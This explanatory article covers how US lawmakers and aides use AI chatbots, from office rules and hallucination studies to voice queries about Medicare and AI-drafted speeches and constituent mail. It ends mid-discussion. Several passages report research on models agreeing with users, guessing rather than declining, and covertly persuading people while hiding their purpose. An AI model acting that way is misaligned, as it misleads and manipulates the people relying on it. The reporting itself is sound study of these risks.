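# How members of the US Congress use AI chatbots and AI-generated content

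## How congressional offices work and how chatbots entered them

Members of the US Congress and their staff now use AI chatbots in much of their ordinary work. A chatbot is a program such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or Grok that answers typed or spoken questions using a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next words. Aides use chatbots to research policy, sort mail and draft speeches, letters and amendments, and some members ask chatbots questions themselves. Separately, and with separate funds, the political parties have begun to use AI-generated images and video in their campaigns.

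Much of what the public knows about chatbot use in Congress comes from two 2026 news reports. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, published by The Washington Post on 13 August, drew on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers, some anonymous, and on internal House and Senate policies the paper had obtained. The Post found that people across both chambers used chatbots under a few rules that staff poorly understood and officials seldom enforced. Nobody it asked knew of a staffer in either chamber who had been formally disciplined for breaking the rules. In *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*, from April, NOTUS reported that over a dozen Democratic senators interviewed over a week described experimenting with chatbots, most commonly Claude, in their official duties and at home.

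Neither the Post nor NOTUS conducted a survey. The House alone employs more than nine thousand people, and a few dozen interviews cannot show what share of them use a chatbot, or how often. The Post's article is most reliable on the rules, because its reporters could compare the written policies with what aides believed them to be. The NOTUS interviews show what senators do themselves, which staff are not a reliable source on, but they are based on the senators' own accounts and come almost entirely from one party. The Post's article includes Republicans such as Sen. Tommy Tuberville, who talks to ChatGPT on long drives.

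### Who does the work

Congress has 535 voting members, 435 in the House and 100 in the Senate. Each has a personal office, called a member office, that hires its own staff and largely sets its own working rules. Federal law limits a House member to 18 permanent employees, plus up to four who work part time or in other limited circumstances. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, a Congressional Research Service study (Petersen, 2023), put the average at 15, with about eight in Washington and nearly seven in the district. House members represent a median of about 743,000 constituents, according to the Committee on House Administration (2021). The district staff include caseworkers, who help constituents deal with federal agencies. The Washington staff handle legislation, the press and the member's schedule.

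Committees hold hearings and do the detailed work on bills. They have their own staff, who tend to specialise. Congress also has support agencies. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers members' policy questions, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost. Each chamber also has an Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' ideas into bill text.

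In December 2025, Noveck argued to a House subcommittee that this workforce is too small for its job. She testified in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year. Spread evenly over 535 offices, that would be about 150,000 each, or some 400 a day. She said that committee staff are roughly 40 percent smaller than in 1980, and that the combined staff of CRS, GAO and CBO has shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s. She added that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision had pushed some of the hardest regulatory questions back onto congressional offices by curtailing the courts' deference to federal agencies.

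Noveck is the chief AI strategist for the state of New Jersey and was arguing for AI tools, so her numbers deserve a second look. The first holds up. By Petersen's count, House committees had 1,991 staff in 1980 and 1,170 in 2023, a fall of 41 percent, and more than half of the loss came in a single year, between 1994 and 1995. The figure for the support agencies rests on an article from 2017 and describes the position then. What her testimony leaves out is that the House as a whole has not shrunk. Its total staff rose from 8,831 in 1977 to 9,247 in 2023. Member offices barely changed in size, leadership offices nearly tripled, and the administrative and technical offices grew more than fourfold. (Petersen counted names in House telephone directories, since no House office appears to keep an authoritative tally, so small differences mean little.)

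The House has kept its headcount but lost subject specialists, and more of the work now falls to generalists in member offices, many of them young. Sydney Broome, 22, whom the Post interviewed, is the only press secretary to Rep. Cleo Fields, a Louisiana Democrat. Before a town hall in a city she did not know well, she asked Claude to list the city's television stations, newspapers and reporters, then called each one. She estimates that AI saves her three or four hours a week.

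### Official work and campaign work

The rules for a piece of AI-written text depend first on who pays for the writing. Taxpayers fund a member's official work, and members may not spend that money on getting elected. Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), official resources include the funds that Congress appropriates for member offices, everything the offices buy with those funds, the rooms they occupy and the paid time of their staff. Nobody may use these resources to draft a campaign speech, statement or press release. A member may not film a campaign commercial in a congressional office or use recordings of House floor proceedings for any political purpose. An aide may work on a campaign, but only on personal time, outside congressional space and without House equipment.

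The subject of a text does not determine whether it counts as official or campaign work. In the mid-1990s a member used his office fax machine and official letterhead to send out a press release about Medicare. Medicare is a legislative matter, but the release severely criticised the record of a prospective election opponent, and the committee found a violation and made its finding public. An office may still put out a statement on an issue that has come up in a campaign if it keeps to the legislation, though the committee advises staff to check first. Violations can also lead to criminal prosecution. In 1993 a former House employee pleaded guilty to theft of government property for drawing his House salary while doing campaign work.

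The manual mentions computers, telephones and fax machines but not chatbots. Still, the same limits should apply to a chatbot subscription that an office buys with official funds. An aide can use the office's chatbot to draft a floor speech on Medicare, but not an attack advertisement. The aide may write the advertisement for the campaign at home that evening, using a personal account. It then falls under election law and the party's own policies, and the AI rules of the House and Senate do not apply to it. Those rules also do not cover the party campaign committees, which work to elect candidates to Congress and raise their own money.

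The Senate has its own ethics rules, but practice in both chambers rests on the same statute, which allows public money to be spent only on the purposes for which Congress appropriated it.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A user types or speaks a question or instruction, called a prompt, to the chatbot. The program adds the earlier conversation and standing instructions from the company that runs it, and feeds all of this text to the language model. The model calculates how likely each word or word fragment is to come next. The program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete, with no step that checks facts.

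The probabilities come from training. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for scientists, describes two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, which includes errors and ends at a cutoff date. In the second, developers adjust the model to follow instructions and give helpful answers, typically using people's ratings of its responses. The second stage also makes the model tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. This tendency is a problem if a legislator uses a chatbot to test an argument.

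A hallucination is a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces the problem to facts that follow no pattern, such as a person's birthday. Even if the date appeared rarely or never in the training data, a model can still write a fluent sentence that gives a wrong one. Models seldom misspell words, because spelling follows consistent patterns. When the company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of one author's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different answers, all wrong.

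Congressional work involves many facts of this sort. Bills are numbered roughly in order of introduction, and the numbers have little to do with the bills' contents, so the surrounding text gives almost no clue to the right number. Staffers told the Post that chatbots occasionally invent bills, which is the error we would expect from this account.

OpenAI's second explanation is that developers compare models on tests that mostly count right answers, so a model can only gain by guessing. On one set of short factual questions, an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, answered 24 percent correctly, got 75 percent wrong and declined to answer 1 percent. A newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 percent correctly, got 26 percent wrong and declined 52 percent. The newer model is much safer for an aide preparing a memo, even though it had slightly fewer right answers.

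Many chatbots can now search the web, and the best-known ones generally do so by default. The program turns the user's prompt into one or more search queries, retrieves pages and adds their text to the material the model uses to write its answer. Search helps most when the task is to look something up. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) reports a test on a long official list of hazardous cargoes, which people use somewhat like a statute book. Search raised the scores of three small models by an average of 25 percentage points, with one rising from 32 to 82 percent.

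Search helps less, and less reliably, on the broader mix of things people ask chatbots. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 real user prompts to models from four companies. OpenAI's model searched the web for 140 of them and Anthropic's for 825. On the prompts where it searched, the OpenAI model scored 3.50 out of 5 for factual accuracy, against 2.81 on the same prompts with search switched off. It still scored higher, 3.97, on the prompts it answered from training alone. The Anthropic model's accuracy fell slightly with search, from 3.41 to 3.29. The scoring was rough, since human annotators came within a point of it only 67 to 77 percent of the time, but it is fairly clear overall that search fills only part of the gap in a model's knowledge.

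Chatbots still make many errors on hard questions, even with web search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested them with 950 deliberately difficult questions on law, medicine, research and coding, each with follow-ups, and checked the claims in the answers. The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5, had a hallucination rate of about 30 percent with web search and about 60 percent without it. Newer models have since been released, and few questions in a congressional office are as hard as these. The type of error matters more here than the rate. Often the chatbot cited a real and suitable source for a detail that the source did not contain, so a link is weak evidence that a sentence is true. Some links are also invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 4.8 percent of the web addresses given by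 eight models with search were made up.

The risk of hallucination also depends on the task. Noveck argued in her testimony that hallucination drops dramatically when staff give the system a fixed set of documents, such as constituents' letters, and ask it only to sort and summarise them. This is plausible because the documents already contain the facts, but she too wanted staff to check the results against the originals.

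### The first uses, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In June 2023, the House approved ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, for limited use, as Roll Call reported in *Lawmakers wrestle with congressional use of AI amid rising risk of deepfakes*. Staff could use it for "research and evaluation" but not yet in their normal work. The office of the Chief Administrative Officer (CAO), who runs the House's technology, formed an advisory group that by December included more than 200 staffers from over 120 offices.

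That month the Committee on House Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023) listed the ways the House was already using AI. The list included letters to constituents, first drafts of talking points, summaries of long documents, and help refining draft bills and their grammar. Nearly every use that made news in 2026 was on the list. Early in 2024 John Clocker, the deputy chief administrative officer, told a House hearing that AI tools were useful for proofreading and for first drafts of memos, press releases and letters.

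The first members to use AI on the House floor did so openly, either as a demonstration or for a special reason. According to NOTUS, in 2023 Rep. Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, read a speech written by AI to show what the models could do. In 2024 Rep. Jennifer Wexton, a Virginia Democrat who had lost her voice to a neurological disease, addressed the House using an AI-generated clone of it.

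Noveck testified that in late 2025 many people in Congress still relied on free and insecure tools because approved ones were unavailable or limited. The Post reported that by August 2026 both chambers had cleared Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House had also cleared Claude. McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices still could not use the more advanced AI tools at the centre of the debate over regulation.

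## Senators who put policy questions to a chatbot

Sen. Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, passes the time on long drives across his state by having voice conversations with ChatGPT. He asks it about Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, and Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes. He told The Washington Post that it was a bit like sitting down to "talk to an expert", and that you cannot know whether the answers are entirely correct, but they put you on the right path.

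The Post did not report his exact questions, ChatGPT's replies, who was driving, whether he or his staff checked anything afterwards, or any effect on his work in the Senate. Raw Story's *Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT how to vote during long Alabama drives* (2026), published the same day, only repeats the Post's account below its headline, and that account doesn't mention asking how to vote. The word "brags" in The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT* is only slightly better supported, since half of his remark was a warning about accuracy. Asking a chatbot how Medicaid works is research, much like reading a briefing paper. There is no evidence that Tuberville has asked one how to vote, which would mean handing over the decision that Alabama's voters gave him.

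He does not appear to have broken any rule. The Senate has cleared ChatGPT for official work, and a general question about Medicare does not disclose constituents' private information. The Post did not report whether he uses a Senate account or his own.

### What other members ask

Sen. Angus King, an independent from Maine who caucuses with the Democrats, consulted Claude during a hearing in April 2026. He was about to press Energy Secretary Chris Wright on the Trump administration's cancellation of renewable energy projects and wanted details of wind and solar capacity, which Claude gave him immediately on his phone. King told NOTUS that he uses Claude "all the time" and finds it very useful for data, but that you have to be careful with its analysis.

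King's distinction between figures and analysis is only partly right. Figures are easier to check, since anyone with the official statistics can do so in a minute or two, but chatbots tend to hallucinate precise facts such as capacity figures. King had little time to check during the hearing, and any mistake would have gone into a public exchange with a cabinet secretary, who might not have caught it.

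While working on a bipartisan housing bill that passed this year, Rep. Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up single-family homes. His question is harder than King's because the answer depends on which investors count as private equity and whose data the chatbot finds. A list of cities could be accurate under one definition and misleading under another.

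Sen. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who has proposed stricter laws for technology companies, uses ChatGPT to look up demographic information, such as the population of Mississippi when she wonders about it while reading. In June 2025 she was still avoiding chatbots because she doubted their accuracy, but by December she had changed her mind, partly after watching her daughter use ChatGPT, according to Business Insider's *Politicians are slowly but surely starting to try out AI for themselves*. She said she does not rely on the answers and still catches the occasional hallucination. Population figures are fairly easy to check because the Census Bureau publishes the official count.

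Sen. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, used AI to analyse the many grant requests he receives from nonprofit groups. The requests contain most of the facts he needs, which lowers the risk that the AI will invent facts. But the applicants are competing for public money, and if a summary leaves out the best part of a request, the group could miss out on a grant without anybody noticing the omission. Sen. Chris Murphy of Connecticut, who wants strict regulation of AI to protect children, runs less risk because he uses Claude as a thesaurus and for help with a phrase he cannot get right.

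In March, Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont released a video in which he asked the chatbot Claude about data privacy, data centres and the effect of AI on politics. He told NOTUS that you cannot understand the technology without getting a sense of it.

These uses are much like the public's. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5 percent of users' political requests to a chatbot.

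Some senators are wary of chatbots. Dick Durbin, the 81-year-old Illinois Democrat, told NOTUS he would be careful with them because he does not trust them completely. Jeff Merkley of Oregon recalled a roughly three-sentence exchange with an early voice assistant, possibly Amazon's Alexa, that he found unnerving. Schatz, who does use AI, gave the most direct criticism, saying that people can be wrong too but AI is "wrong more often."

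### Listening instead of reading

The main difference between Tuberville's case and the others is that he listens to the answers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, a help page from the autumn of 2026, describes how the spoken version works. In Standard, the simplest mode, the program turns the user's speech into text, the model writes a reply, and the program reads it aloud. In Live, the newest mode, a separate model listens and speaks at the same time, so the user can interrupt it. Live can search the web, and it shows its answer on the screen as it speaks. The service also works through CarPlay, Apple's system for using phone apps on a car's dashboard. Tuberville may have had somewhat different options in the summer.

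OpenAI advises users to check important information, especially when the answer depends on the date. It also advises drivers to set up the app before they leave and not to handle the device while the car is moving, so a driver who follows this advice can't check an answer until he stops.

Someone reading a chatbot's answer can go back over a sentence, notice a condition in the middle of it and open a link if there is one. A driver hears the sentence once. He can ask ChatGPT to repeat it or to name its source, but the reply comes from the same model, and he cannot open a document whose title he has only heard. Rules with several thresholds and dollar amounts are hard to follow by ear, and much of Medicare consists of such rules. (If Tuberville was a passenger, he could have looked at the screen.)

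He can still check the conversation later, because ChatGPT adds a transcript to the chat when it ends, although OpenAI warns that the transcript may not match exactly what either side said. But he would have to remember that something needed checking, and people are not very good at suspecting a chatbot's mistakes. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), participants followed 84.7 percent of a health chatbot's correct answers and 58.7 percent of its incorrect ones. When the chatbot took on the manner of a health department, they followed only 9.1 percent of its incorrect answers.

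Friendliness seems to have the opposite effect. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm conversational style, specifically when its information was incorrect. Some who highly trusted chatbots checked an answer by asking the same chatbot again. Neither experiment involved drivers, and a pleasant speaking voice may not have the same effect as warm wording. Still, these results give some reason to worry about a manner roughly like that of two OpenAI voices, which the company describes as "Calm and affirming" and "Confident and optimistic".

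### An example: does Medicare pay for a nursing home?

Nobody has published Tuberville's questions, but a senator might ask, for example, whether Medicare pays for long-term care in a nursing home.

The correct answer is no. Medicare and the supplementary policies known as Medigap do not pay for long-term care, including nursing-home care, according to the official Medicare page *Long-term care*. Most nursing-home care is custodial, meaning help with everyday activities such as dressing, bathing and eating. Medicare does not cover custodial care if it is the only care a person needs, according to the Medicare page *Nursing home care*.

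Medicare does pay for some short stays. Under the rules in *Skilled nursing facility care*, it covers up to 100 days in each benefit period for a patient who needs daily nursing or therapy from professionals. The patient must first spend at least three consecutive days as a hospital inpatient, and must generally enter a Medicare-certified facility within 30 days of leaving. In 2026 the patient pays a deductible of $1,736, unless the hospital stay has already used it up, and then nothing for the first 20 days. The charge is $217 a day from day 21 to day 100, and after that the patient pays everything. A full 100-day stay therefore costs the patient $17,360 in daily charges on top of the deductible, before any supplementary insurance.

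Medicaid is the main public payer for long stays. It pays the largest share of the country's long-term care, according to the Administration for Community Living, a federal agency for older and disabled people, but only for people who have low enough incomes and meet their state's other requirements.

Suppose ChatGPT replies, "Yes, Medicare covers up to 100 days of nursing-home care." The number is real and would sound familiar to someone who half remembers the rule. But the reply should have begun with "No," and it leaves out the required hospital stay, the need for skilled care and the daily charge. The senator could conclude that Medicare pays for at least the first three months in a nursing home.

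That mistake would matter most in a vote on Medicaid, because a senator who thought that Medicare paid for long-term nursing-home care would expect a Medicaid cut to leave most residents untouched. Medicaid covered 44 percent of the cost of long-term institutional care in 2023. While Congress was considering large Medicaid savings in 2025, KFF, a health policy research organisation, warned in *5 Key Facts About Nursing Facilities and Medicaid* (2025) that states might respond to federal cuts by paying nursing facilities less, which could lead to fewer staff and worse care. Nearly 15,000 facilities and their 1.2 million residents could be affected.

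The misunderstanding is common. *Medicaid Home Care (HCBS) in 2025* (Mohamed, Burns and O'Malley Watts, 2026) reports that four in ten adults wrongly believe Medicare is the main source of coverage for low-income people who need nursing or home care. Much of what people write about the subject presumably contains the same error, and models learn from that writing.

A more careful answer can still mislead if it is incomplete. ChatGPT might mention the required three days in hospital but not that time under observation does not count towards them. Suppose a constituent's father arrives at a hospital on Monday, spends the night under observation, becomes an inpatient on Tuesday and leaves on Thursday. He has spent three nights there but has only two qualifying days, because Medicare does not count the day of discharge either. A senator relying on ChatGPT's answer would tell the family that he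 qualifies. He might still qualify if he has a Medicare Advantage plan, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, because some of these plans waive the rule. A flat "no" to the original question would also do harm, because it would hide a benefit worth thousands of dollars to someone recovering from a broken hip.

The amounts also go out of date. On 17 November CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, published *2027 Medicare Parts A & B Premiums and Deductibles* (2026), which raises the daily charge to $222 and the deductible to $1,776 for 2027. A model that does not search the web will keep giving the old figures for as long as it is in use.

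### How often chatbots get such questions right

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this kind of question in *CIVI*. They used a model to write 4,097 multiple-choice questions about 576 official web pages from the United States, Canada and Australia. The pages covered health, social protection, public safety and the economy. Two researchers checked every question against its page. Ten models answered the questions with access to a web search tool.

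The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 78.3 percent of the questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 72.9 percent, and GPT-5.2 Chat, the company's standard consumer model in the test, scored 68.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 63.1 percent. Five people with a search engine and no time limit averaged 92.7 percent on 150 of the same questions.

Each question had eight options, one or more of them correct, and a model scored nothing unless it picked exactly the right set. Picking only two of three correct options counted as wrong, so a score of 73 percent does not mean that 27 percent of the model's statements were false. Such strict marking still seems right for the Medicare question, because an answer that gives the 100 days but leaves out the hospital stay could mislead a senator.

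Two of the detailed results are relevant to Tuberville's questions. The ten models averaged 65.6 percent on federal questions, 62.6 percent on state and provincial ones and 56.7 percent on local ones. Medicare's rules are federal, while Medicaid's vary by state, so we would expect slightly worse answers about Medicaid. Liu and colleagues also traced 72.1 percent of the errors to retrieval, which broadly means the model had not searched or had not found the right page. Better searching could fix many of these errors. The researchers gave every model the same outside search tool, so the commercial apps may perform differently. Newer models have also come out since.

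Other studies give very different numbers, mostly because their questions differed. In *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), GPT-4.5 correctly answered just over 92 percent of multiple-choice questions about British government health guidance, and about 96 percent of those on guidance written for the public. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports a much worse result. In February 2025, the researchers questioned five chatbots, including ChatGPT, and chose subjects where misinformation was already common, such as vaccines, stem cells and cancer. Researchers at Penn State found chatbots nearly 76 percent accurate on everyday health questions from ordinary users.

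All three of these studies concern health and medicine rather than who pays for care, so CIVI is more relevant to Tuberville's questions. Its results suggest that a chatbot with web search gets most questions about public programs right and a substantial minority at least partly wrong. Tuberville similarly described the chatbot as an expert who may not be fully correct, although he could not tell whether an answer was correct from how it sounded. None of the four studies tested the model behind the Live voice mode.

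### Whether the conversation changes minds

A chatbot could also influence a senator's opinions even if all its facts are correct. In one survey, 27 percent of federal policymakers and senior staff said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026).

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment. The researchers randomly assigned American voters to discuss a policy issue with a chatbot and measured how far their views moved towards the position the model tends to express. The average shift was 3.5 percentage points, at least as large as the effect of professional campaign advertising, but it came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue one side. Those instructions moved opinions by more than 10 points compared with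 ordinary conversation. Without such instructions, the researchers detected no effect, and their margin of error was small enough to rule out the smallest shift they had decided beforehand would matter.

This is good news for a senator who asks a neutral question about how Medicaid works. The effect is less clear when he asks for the best arguments against expanding it, because he is then choosing which side the chatbot argues. He might come away surer of a view he already held, and the tendency of models to agree with their users makes this more likely. An experiment that measures movement towards the model's position is not designed to detect such a change.

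Aldahoul and colleagues also compared the positions of 43 models with those of legislators, judges and voters. They found that a model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another. A user who has heard that chatbots lean left and adjusts for it will therefore sometimes adjust in the wrong direction.

Companies can steer a chatbot too, because they write its standing instructions. The Post pointed out that Congress is supposed to regulate the companies that make chatbots, though it did not report that any company had used one to influence members. If one did, the effect could be considerable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes three experiments, covering 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, in which participants rated their agreement before and after talking with a model. The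 methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that models instructed to hide their purpose raised the share of participants who signed real British petitions by more than 10 percentage points.

Disclosure gives some protection against a chatbot designed to persuade. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers told some participants in advance that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and showed them its instructions. The chatbot was then less persuasive on all 60 of the British policy issues tested. Senators would not have this protection if a company tried to influence them in secret.

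All of these experiments used members of the public. Senators may well be harder to persuade, because they have voting records, parties and staff to hold them to their positions. But knowledge of politics may not protect them much, since Aldahoul and colleagues found that voters with a strong interest in politics were just as easy to persuade as other voters.

### Staff, lobbyists and search engines

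The obvious defence of Tuberville and the others is that their usual sources also make mistakes. There is direct evidence of this for Medicare. Dugan, Peterson and colleagues had people pose as customers and contact the free counselling services that help Americans choose Medicare coverage (*Accuracy of Medicare Information Provided by State Health Insurance Assistance Programs*, 2025). Of 306 attempts, 39.9 percent did not lead to a completed conversation, often because nobody returned the call. In the 184 completed conversations, counsellors accurately answered 94.3 percent of questions about how traditional Medicare differs from Medicare Advantage, but only 26.1 percent of questions about whether a particular doctor was in a plan's network.

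These results give some support to both sides. A chatbot always answers, and on a narrow factual question it might easily be more accurate than a counsellor who gets one in four right. But a senator is more likely to ask a general question about how the program works, and the counsellors did very well on the general question. Official documents also contain errors. The text of CMS's announcement for 2027 dates one of the 2026 hospital charges to 2025, although the table below it has the right year. Medicare now directs beneficiaries to chatbots through its page *Conversational AI*, which explains how to find apps that answer questions about benefits and coverage.

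Chatbots compare less favourably with web search. The five people who outscored every model in CIVI used a search engine, though they also had unlimited time, which senators don't have. A search engine shows users where each result comes from before they read it, so they can choose the Medicare site over an insurance broker's. When a chatbot answers aloud, it has already selected its sources without showing users the options.

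Lobbyists probably mislead members more often than chatbots do, if selective facts count as well as false claims. But a senator knows whom a lobbyist works for and can allow for that bias, and he can stop taking calls from one who has lied to him. He cannot allow for a chatbot's errors in the same way, because they do not follow a particular interest.

Staff also make mistakes, but they can be held accountable for them. Sen. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, tells her aides that they are personally responsible for any information they give her, whether or not AI helped produce it. When a senator asks ChatGPT himself, no aide has that responsibility, so he would have to check the answer or ask someone to do it when he gets back to the office.

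The nursing-home question would not take long to research. The Congressional Research Service's *Who Pays for Long-Term Services and Supports?* (2025) reports that Medicaid accounts for 45.6 percent of national spending on long-term care, and members of Congress can ask the service's analysts to explain the rest.

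## Speeches, press releases and letters written in a member's name

Aides draft much of what members of Congress say in public and send to constituents, and they now use chatbots to produce some of those drafts. The Washington Post found people in both chambers using chatbots to write speeches and news releases and to sort constituents' mail. Some of the senators who spoke to NOTUS also draft speeches with AI.

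An aide who writes a speech this way typically tells the chatbot the occasion, the length and the member's position, and pastes in background material such as a summary of the bill. The chatbot returns a draft within about a minute. The aide then asks for changes, checks the facts, rewrites whatever sounds wrong and sends the text to a senior colleague or the member for approval.

A news release usually also needs a quotation from the member. Press aides commonly make these up, and the member or a senior aide approves them. *Generative AI Use Policy*, a template that congressional offices can adapt, forbids staff to use AI to create fabricated quotes or false statements attributed to the member. Read literally, this rules out asking a chatbot for the quotation, because the member has not said the words yet, but the same is true of a quotation an aide makes up. Either one becomes genuine only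 when someone with the authority to approve it has read and approved it.

A chatbot has less room to make things up when an aide starts from an existing text, as in simplifying or translating. Aubrey Wilson, who trains congressional staff for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works to strengthen legislatures, told Tews (2026) in *Can Congress Use AI?* that her favourite use of AI is explaining complicated policy in language that constituents can understand. She also said that many district offices translate information about federal services into other languages. However, an aide who cannot read the translation has no good way to check it.

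### Writing in the member's voice

Staffers complain that chatbots' writing can be formulaic and clunky. One remedy is to give the chatbot a member's past statements to imitate. A Democratic staffer told the Post that his office was exploring this after he heard that another office was doing it successfully.

The simplest way to make a draft sound like the member is to paste several old speeches or op-eds into the prompt. An office can also store a larger collection and have the program retrieve the passages most relevant to each request. Either way, the language model predicts words that would plausibly follow those examples, so the draft picks up the member's favourite phrases and often his positions.

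A model that draws on a member's past statements may repeat positions the member no longer holds. Former aides wrote many of those statements, so the "voice" it imitates may be partly theirs. If the member has said nothing about a new issue, the model may still produce a fluent paragraph with a position the member has never taken.

The office of Rep. Jake Auchincloss, the Massachusetts Democrat who read an AI-written speech to the House in 2023, built a "JDA bot", named after his initials, and fed it all of his public writing. The bot keeps track of his positions, but he does not use it to write his speeches. An aide can check the bot's answer about an old position against the original, but only Auchincloss could say whether he meant a new statement written in his voice.

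Offices that restrict AI use may feel at a disadvantage. A Republican press secretary whose office has stricter limits told the Post that this was unfair to her. She said her office "could churn out so many op-eds" if it were more relaxed about AI. Her complaint is understandable, but newspapers publish a member's op-ed because it gives that member's view, and using AI to write more op-eds does not give the member more views to express.

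### Sorting and answering the mail

Letters and emails usually go first to a junior aide or an intern, who records the subject and the writer's position. When many people write about the same issue, the office sends all of them one approved letter. Unusual messages get their own replies. A chatbot can group the messages, count the opinions, draft the standard letter and adapt it to each writer. House rules bar staff from giving a chatbot constituents' personal information, so they must remove it first.

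If 300 people write about a plan to close a rural post office, a chatbot could quickly report that most of them oppose it. Three of the letters might come from people who receive medicine by mail and have no pharmacy nearby. Those may be the most useful letters, but a short summary could easily leave them out.

Michael Neblo, a political scientist at Ohio State University, addressed this problem in testimony to a House subcommittee. *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Neblo, 2025) argues that AI can find trends across thousands of messages but should be "a subsidy for human attention, not a substitute". Neblo wants offices to spend the time they save on conversations with constituents, such as the online town halls he has studied for two decades. He estimates that only about one in seven citizens contacts a member in a year, so even a perfect summary of the mail leaves out most of the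 district.

In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023), Fu, Newman and colleagues asked 120 people who listed politics as a hobby to act as legislative staffers and each answer three emails based on real letters to elected officials. One group wrote without help, another could ask GPT-3, an early large language model, for single sentences, and the third could get a whole draft with one click.

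People given whole AI drafts took an average of 8.5 minutes to answer all three emails, compared with 16.4 minutes for those who wrote unaided. People given single-sentence suggestions took 15.8 minutes, probably because choosing between suggestions took time. The earlier estimate was that an average office receives about 400 communications a day. At the speeds in the experiment, replying to each one individually would take about 36 hours of writing a day without AI and 19 hours with whole drafts. Since 19 hours a day is more than two full-time jobs, offices will probably keep using standard letters unless they stop checking the AI drafts.

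Some participants stopped checking the model's drafts, or at least stopped editing them. They sent 26 percent of the 120 whole drafts unedited and discarded only two. On average, the model wrote about three-quarters of the text in the final replies. Real aides would probably be more careful because they know their member and can lose their jobs, but they also have far more emails to answer than the participants' three.

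One participant who received single-sentence suggestions complained that most of them began with "I agree!" In a letter from a member of Congress, those words commit the member to the constituent's position, and the next constituent to write may hold the opposite one.

### Three offices, three policies

Each office decides how much of this to allow. Wilson told Tews that the staff of some members with a background in technology have fully adopted AI, while other members have banned it completely.

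Sen. Elissa Slotkin's rules have become more detailed this year. In April she told NOTUS that her aides should use their best discretion and were personally responsible for what they gave her. By August she and her staff had worked out a new policy, the Post reported. Aides may use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to generate "final products" such as floor speeches or public remarks. They must take AI training and may not upload personal information about constituents or the senator. Her office also does unannounced spot checks. Slotkin said she did not want to ban the newest tools but also did not want "absolute schlock" in her memos.

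The term "final products" in Slotkin's policy is hard to apply. If a chatbot writes a speech and an aide changes a tenth of it, it is unclear who generated the final product. The participants who got whole drafts from GPT-3 mostly stayed close to them, but it isn't obvious that this would have broken Slotkin's rule. A spot check could settle some cases if the inspector read the aide's conversation with the chatbot as well as the finished text.

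Sydney Broome, the press secretary to Rep. Cleo Fields, does not use AI to produce anything in Fields's name, which she called "a bit of a gray area". She will ask Claude for a reporter's email address, but she writes the email herself. Her professors similarly let students use AI for research but never to write from scratch. Her rule is stricter than Slotkin's because it also excludes AI first drafts. It is also less likely to last, since nobody else enforces it and Fields's next press secretary may not keep it.

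The third office paid for ChatGPT and Claude and let aides use them as they pleased, a former senior Republican House staffer who worked there told the Post. He was unsure what the House rules were or whether his team had followed them. "We just had a free-for-all," he said. He described no harm from this, but if an aide had pasted a constituent's medical history into a chatbot, the office might never have found out.

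A written policy does not guarantee compliance either. The press secretary who envied other offices' op-eds recently caught her press assistant breaking their office's policy by using AI, and the two had "a very robust conversation", as she put it, about not using it in the member's voice. Slotkin's combination of training and inspections looks like the best of these approaches, though it is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

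The template policy lets staff use AI for first drafts of newsletters and for standard replies that contain no personal data, but people must make the final editorial decisions on public material. Each aide is responsible for the content they approve, and staff must report suspected misuse.

### Is this just ghostwriting?

The argument for treating a chatbot as another ghostwriter has three premises: members have long used words that other people wrote, they make those words their own by approving them and taking responsibility for them, and they can do the same with a chatbot's words. If all three are true, a speech drafted by a chatbot is as much the member's own as one drafted by an aide.

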